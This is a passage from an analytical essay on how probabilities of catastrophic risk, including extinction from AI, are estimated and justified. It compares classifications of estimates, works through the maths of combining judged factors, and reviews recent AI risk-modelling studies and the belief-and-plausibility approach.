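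Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to specific models, data or analytical arguments. They considered this unsurprising, since the other methods also face serious difficulties, and recommended more structured ways of collecting expert opinion on AI. But they also cited a warning from Granger Morgan, a specialist in expert elicitation, against using subjective opinion on highly ambiguous subjects for which reliable expertise may not exist. Four years after Beard and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar observation about AI forecasts but drew a much stronger conclusion, and their objection to the forecasts is close to Morgan's warning.

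A single danger, and even a single source, could fall under more than one method. Beard and colleagues list asteroid estimates under projections from past impacts, large astronomical models, and individual opinion. The opinion category includes a 2004 paper by Clark Chapman, who presented a good deal of evidence but used no specific method to draw his conclusion from it. They classed one of the AI sources as partly subjective even though it used a fault tree.

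Beard and colleagues rated each method from "very low" to "high" on four criteria. Rigor is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles unknowns. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how much it helps with policy and communication. They described the ratings as informal, so the ratings are themselves judgments.

In the rigor ratings, opinion sometimes equaled or outranked counts and models. Projections from past events and simple models got a "low", below the "low to medium" for one person's opinion. Surveys of experts scored "medium", the same as fault trees. Structured elicitation scored between medium and high, and only the large models got a clear "high". Individual opinion did very badly on uncertainty, mainly because people are overconfident and few report a range.

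One case helps explain the low rating for simple models. Two groups estimated the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same model, multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Seth Baum replied to the paper in 2020. His summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, starts with how the event is defined. Every such probability is the chance of exceeding some threshold of severity, such as the collapse of civilization or the death of everyone, so analysts must estimate how bad a nuclear war would be as well as how likely it is. He also noticed that the methods rated as giving the best results tend to be the hardest to use.

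Baum then questioned whether analysts always need a number. An action that reduces a risk and has no disadvantages is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are also often less interested in the final figure than in what they can learn from the analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with much of this. But restricting the release of AI models does have disadvantages, so the size of the risk matters when deciding whether to do it.

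### Resemblance and influence

Beard and colleagues build on Tonn and Stiefel and endorse most of their recommendations, and Baum was answering Beard and colleagues. The only evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay drew on any of these writers is resemblance. The closest match is Knight's view that the types differ only in degree. But people have long divided reasoning into induction and deduction, and anyone who asks where a probability comes from is likely to think of counting, calculating and guessing, so Narayanan and Kapoor could easily have reached their three kinds without reading Knight or Starr.

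The classifications also differ in what they were for and in how they treated mixed estimates:

| Classification | Categories | Purpose | Does it rank them? | Does it allow for mixing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A priori, statistical, estimates | To explain profit | By how well people can measure them, but not as guides to action | Yes, with "all gradations" between types |
| Starr, Rudman and Whipple | Real, statistical, predicted, perceived | To compare public fears with data and calculations | Not in the definitions, though critics saw a preference for experts' figures | Partly, since predicted risk uses historical studies |
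| Funtowicz and Ravetz | Grades for data, theory, acceptance and agreement | To show how good a number is | Yes, in the data column: records, then calculations, then guesses | Yes, each input can have its own grades |
| Tonn and Stiefel | Procedures for turning evidence into a probability | To improve estimates of human extinction | No single procedure comes first | Yes, experts see the results of every method |
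| Beard and colleagues | Analytical, modeling, subjective, structured | To help researchers choose a method | Scores on four criteria, with no overall winner | Yes, one danger or source can fall under several methods |

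## Whether the three-way split describes practice or ranks it

Unlike most earlier writers, Narayanan and Kapoor sort probabilities to decide which ones a government may act on. Their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology also describes how people arrive at risk estimates, but their rule for when governments may rely on those estimates could be right even if that description is wrong.

### Which conclusions need the description

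Narayanan and Kapoor make three descriptive claims: most risk estimates come from past observations, probabilities usually have a grounded method behind them, and a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways. They also set a rule that a government limiting people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public. They add that an explanation matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on openly released AI models would hurt some companies far more than others.

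The rule does not depend on how insurers or engineers work. Even if actuaries had always guessed their rates, a company could still ask why the state had banned its product, and "a panel thought the risk was 3%" would still be a poor answer. Narayanan and Kapoor later defended a similar rule in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* without using the three-way split.

Their explanation of why AI forecasts mislead people does depend on the split describing practice accurately. They think people trust numbers too readily because most numbers come from a sound method, so people trust a guess about AI more than they should. This explanation applies specifically to AI forecasts only if other published risk estimates are better grounded. Many are, but estimates of hurricane losses and asteroid casualties also contain opinions that aren't visible in the final figure, so people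 may be trusting those numbers too much as well.

The conclusion that nothing justifies an AI extinction estimate follows only if there are no other methods besides the three and a combination of them would also fail. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases, theory and judgment each cannot support the whole probability, but in a mixed estimate each method only has to support its own part. A forecaster might measure how fast computing power has grown and use judgment for the rest.

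Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the rest is what matters. They say the "central sources of uncertainty" are whether someone will build a superintelligent AI and whether we would lose control over it, and they think past cases give no evidence about either. A mixed estimate would then leave the largest unknowns to judgment. That is a good reason to distrust such an estimate, but it comes from examining those particular unknowns, not from sorting estimates into three kinds.

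### The objection from mixing

A critic could cite the older fields against Narayanan and Kapoor. Nuclear regulators asked for pipe-break frequencies that include experts' multipliers, the IPCC published low-confidence sea-level projections that draw on expert elicitation, and courts hear percentages from actuarial scales whose items psychologists chose by judgment. If governments may rely on such numbers, the use of judgment is not enough to disqualify an estimate.

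The asteroid estimate contains judgment too, but this does not defeat Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They reject AI extinction estimates because they see nothing but judgment in them, and accepting an estimate that rests partly on judgment does not commit them to accepting one that rests on it entirely.

Their defenders can therefore reply that an estimate should be assessed by how far data and tested models limit the part left to judgment. This standard is reasonable, but it does not rank sources. An analyst applying it asks how much the estimate would change if the experts were wrong, or if a count of three hurricanes or an untested model were misleading.

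### One judged factor and five

Suppose an estimate is the product of several factors, and all but one are known exactly from data. An expert is 90% sure that the remaining factor lies between 0.01 and 0.1, a tenfold range. Multiplying by the known factors scales both ends of the range equally, so the final estimate also has a tenfold range.

Now suppose that experts must judge five factors, each with a tenfold 90% range. If the factors are independent and each follows a log-normal curve, some errors will partly cancel out. On a scale where each step multiplies by ten, every range is one unit wide. The squares of the widths add up, so the width for the product is

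√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

The product's 90% range therefore spans a factor of 10^√5, or about 170. If its middle value is 1 in 10,000, the range runs from about 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 760.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models assume this, although it is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so somebody who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. If every pair of factors has a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, the range spans √(5 + 20ρ) orders of magnitude. A correlation of 0.5 gives a range of about 7,500-fold, and perfect correlation gives 100,000-fold.

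Data can greatly narrow the range of an estimate without removing judgment. If measurements narrowed four of the five independent factors to a twofold range and the fifth stayed tenfold, the product would have a range of about 15-fold. But a single judged factor with a thousandfold range would produce a wider range than five with tenfold ranges, so an analyst learns little from counting how many inputs are opinions.

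The calculation also assumes that the experts' ranges are accurate, but experts tend to make them too narrow. If the true range of each factor were a hundredfold instead of tenfold, the range for the product of five would be about 30,000-fold. Data from outside the panel can guard against this, as asteroid counts do for the chance of a catastrophic impact. AI extinction forecasts have no such limit, which is the best argument for treating them differently.

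### How narrow is narrow enough

Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how well supported an estimate has to be, and leave policymakers to decide whether a justification meets "the threshold that they are comfortable with". Like Knight, they think estimates differ in degree, so a reader might expect them to set a cutoff for acceptable ones.

A single cutoff would not work for every decision, though, because whether an estimate is precise enough depends on the decision as well as the evidence. Suppose a regulator will act if the yearly chance of an accident is above 1 in 10,000. An estimate of 1 in 10 million with a 170-fold range has an upper end of about 1 in 760,000, so the regulator can safely do nothing. An estimate of 1 in 5,000 with only a tenfold range runs from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 1,600, which leaves the regulator unsure whether to act.

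A government that refuses to put a number on a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Counting only money, the rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 2%, since 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 trillion is $10 billion. A minister who rejects every estimate and doesn't adopt the rule makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below 2%. She may have other reasons, such as believing that the state needs strong evidence before it interferes. But if she cares about costs and benefits at all, she has implicitly judged the risk.

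Narayanan and Kapoor do have such a reason. They hold that the burden of evidence falls on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting freedom. They would examine possible underestimates just as closely if people used low estimates to argue for restrictions. This is a defensible political principle, and it supports their conclusion better than their account of risk practice does.

They also recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. In a comment under the essay, a reader asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy chosen only to do no harm if the risk is low could be far too weak if it is high, and policymakers need some estimate of the odds to decide how much that matters.

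Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on judgment about extinction risk. In their 2024 essay, they write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase that risk, but they give no count or model for the claim and promise to argue for it in a later essay. The claim may be true, but a policymaker who followed their advice partly for that reason would be acting on an unquantified judgment estimate.

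### Confidence and the case for giving a number anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can have different implications for policymakers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI extinction forecasts do badly on two of the paper's dimensions of confidence, a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. Suppose one town's engineers put the yearly chance of a flood at 1% after studying a century of river levels. In another town, three engineers without records estimate 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The second town's middle estimate is also 1%, but that town should probably pay for more measurements before it builds a wall.

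These two dimensions suit the argument better than the three-way split does, because they come in degrees and apply as easily to a frequency or a model as to an opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor used the 2022 forecasting tournament as evidence of a wide range of opinion. Its figures are four years old and do not show what the AI experts or the superforecasters believe today, but they still show how little the two groups agreed after months of argument. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI, so better evidence about AI alone might not have settled them.

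Molly Hickman, who answered the essay in 2024, was defending the main activity of her employer, Metaculus, but her arguments don't depend on who she works for. She isn't surprised that people with different worldviews give different probabilities, and thinks stating those probabilities helps people see where they disagree. Phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. She also thinks much of the value of forecasting extinction lies in identifying warning signs and scenarios to avoid, and that the exact spread of the forecasts matters less.

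In one of her examples, an optimist puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%. Both would become more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The optimist, who gave such an attack a 1% chance, would go from one in a million to one in a thousand. The pessimist, who gave it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

The optimist's numbers contradict one another. If she gives the attack a 1% chance and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it happened, her present estimate must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, rather than one in a million. The example supports Hickman's claim that numbers make beliefs easier to examine, since nobody could have found this contradiction if she had only said "unlikely". It also illustrates the complaint that tiny probabilities are often little more than figures of speech.

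Hickman's historical example is stronger. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's forecast was 34% within days of the question opening, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, when some published commentary still predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. The forecasters had no obvious reference class, but they gave a better warning than that commentary did.

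That question had an answer within three months, so people could check the forecast. Hickman suggests using short-term questions about AI in the same way, by trusting forecasters more if they have predicted AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill at predicting milestones, but doubt that it carries over to predicting extinction. Neither side has a way to test whether it does.

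### Engineering methods in AI risk models

Since the 2024 essay, several groups have tried to give estimates of AI risk more structure by adapting methods from reactor safety and aerospace. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows the practice of tracing, step by step, how a hazard could lead to harm. Assessors start from a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, then work forward to possible harms and backward from harms to causes.

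To build a fault tree for a power grid, engineers can divide it into generators, transformers and breakers and combine the failure rates of these parts. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Its behavior can also change with new training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Instead of simply building a fault tree, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact probabilities, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This makes the reasoning clearer, but someone still has to choose the band.

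*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* divides the inputs into experimental, historical and expert data. Historical and expert data match Narayanan and Kapoor's frequency and judgment estimates fairly well, but experiments take the place of theory. For example, an experimenter might measure how often an AI system can break into a test computer, which is neither a record of past crimes nor a calculation from first principles. Jackson and colleagues want to combine the three types of data and do not rank them. They see the growing use of expert elicitation as partly a way to make up for tests that don't measure what a risk model needs.

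*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how one group fills that gap. The group would have preferred to calculate risk directly from an AI system's abilities but could not, so it asked experts to estimate what each level of ability would mean for each part of the risk. It cited the nuclear industry as a precedent. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers and then answered again.

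### Where the numbers in a ransomware model come from

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated the yearly damage from each as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world without useful AI, then asked how AI would change them. Their most detailed example is about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In it, groups of about ten people target businesses with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers break in through a known software flaw, lock the files and threaten to publish stolen copies.

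The model's developers printed the origin of many inputs, so a reader can trace them:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| People or groups using the main ransomware services | 700 | Assumption, guided by a count of about 190 for one large service |
| Ten-person groups among them | 200 | Assumption that about a third are of this size |
| Share targeting businesses of this size | 40% | Assumption, guided by data on victims |
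| Share that both lock and steal files | 40% | One published figure, chosen from several that conflict |
| Share that break in through a software flaw | 29% | Survey data on attacks |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | Choice based on three calculations |
| Effect of AI on these and other factors | Varies | Nine experts, with a language model for comparison |

Multiplying 200 groups by the three percentages gives about 10 groups. Murray and colleagues put the 90% range at 1 to 40. Figures for the share of groups that both lock and steal files ranged from 30% to over 90%, partly because the sources measured different things. The choice of source for that share alone could change the estimate from about 7 groups to more than 20.

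It can be hard to classify an estimate as frequency, model or judgment, as with the number of attacks per group. Murray and colleagues first estimated how much time the group's members had to work, which gave about 150 attacks a year. They then took three to four successful attacks per person from historical records, assumed that one attack in ten succeeds, and multiplied by ten people to get about 350. They also assumed that a group needs one ransom a month to stay motivated, which implied 400. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, giving the most weight to working time.

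The figure of 350, labelled historical, depends on a success rate from elsewhere in the model and on how one reads the records. Some of the records count attacks per "affiliate", a term the model also uses for a whole ten-person group. If the affiliates in those records were groups of that size, the same data would give about 35 attacks a year. Many affiliates work alone or in pairs, so the true figure may lie between the two.

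The total number of attacks is the number of groups multiplied by the attacks per group. If the two factors were independent and log-normal, their 90% ranges of 40-fold and nearly 7-fold would combine to a range of about 60-fold. The model uses other distributions, so this is only a rough guide. Even for a crime that happens every day, and before considering AI, the available data leave a lot of room for judgment.

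To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts saw hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated each factor for an AI system able to solve them. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 estimates. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every level for one factor.

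Because this took so long, people made these estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues instructed Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. A human expert then checked its answers for plausibility. In the scenario that both estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

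Narayanan and Kapoor's three kinds of estimate don't include an opinion from a language model. Such an opinion resembles a judgment estimate because no full calculation supports it, but no person holds it. Jackson and colleagues also see a danger of circularity, since AI systems would be helping to measure the risk from AI systems.

In two scenarios, the results suggested that current AI reduces the risk. The language model had sometimes argued that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. They calculated the average of some factors as

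(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, the average is 13.5. If the language model kept 10 as the most likely value but gave a range of 5 to 15, the average would fall to 10. The estimated risk would drop by about a quarter just because the language model had expressed less uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues warn readers not to use their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see precisely where they disagree, which the detailed appendix makes possible. They did better than the Reactor Safety Study at labeling the different kinds of estimate separately. Murray and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what governments should do with such figures for now, but hope to improve the figures, as nuclear engineers did over decades.

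Jackson and colleagues think the evidence a model needs depends on its use. A rough model may be enough to show which of two defenses helps more, even if its total is badly wrong, while a legal limit on risk may require a cautious upper estimate. Ransomware modelers can look for more crime records, but Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, because none has happened.

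### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) proposed that experts report how much they don't know separately from how likely they think a catastrophe is. Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and also co-wrote the workshop paper on AI risk modeling. He took his method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that can represent uncertainty without reducing it to a single probability.

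He explains it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The "belief" that the next roll will show a star measures the evidence for it, and is 1/6 because one side in six certainly has a star. The "plausibility" measures what remains possible after counting the evidence against a star, and is 4/6 because only two sides are known to be blank. One of the three sides seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

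Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: C for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N for certainty that it will not, and I for ignorance. Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. Only the last formula requires a guess about the hidden sides, namely that stars are as common there as on the visible ones. If each hidden side were instead equally likely to be starred or blank, the probability would be 5/12.

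This matters more when ignorance is large. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, a group worried about AI gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and a group of skeptics gave 0.1%. Lohn shows that 25% could mean C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or it could mean C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, in which case the experts have almost no evidence either way. Splitting the ignorance evenly in the second case would give about 50% instead of 25%, so the number would depend almost entirely on a convention.

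The two groups could even have the same belief. If C is 0.0005 for both, the skeptics could reach 0.1% with N = 0.4995, and the worried group could reach 25% with N = 0.0015. They would then disagree about the evidence against extinction and about how much anyone knows. Lohn doesn't think this is what they meant, since their written arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction. His point is that a single probability can't show which disagreement they have.

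He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A government could start asking its advisers these questions now. It would also need a record of sources, because the answers wouldn't show whether the evidence came from counts, models or opinions.

Combining several experts' answers takes more judgment. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. One rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Another removes the conflict and rescales the remainder, giving 4.2% for both. An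 analyst could thus report a belief from 3% to 32% for the same 15% and 20%, depending on how they treat the rest of each answer and any conflict.

Lohn acknowledges that these varied results are an important shortcoming, and says belief, plausibility and probability are all attempts to quantify the unknowable. He wants policymakers to be as skeptical of experts' views on the strength of evidence as of their probabilities. The extra questions can at least show whether 15% meant "probably not" or "I have no idea".

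Belief and plausibility figures would not settle the dispute about restricting AI. If experts have little evidence either way, belief in extinction is close to zero and its plausibility is close to one. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a high belief before a government limits anyone's freedom, while Lohn expects that alarmingly high plausibility figures could lead governments to act more aggressively.
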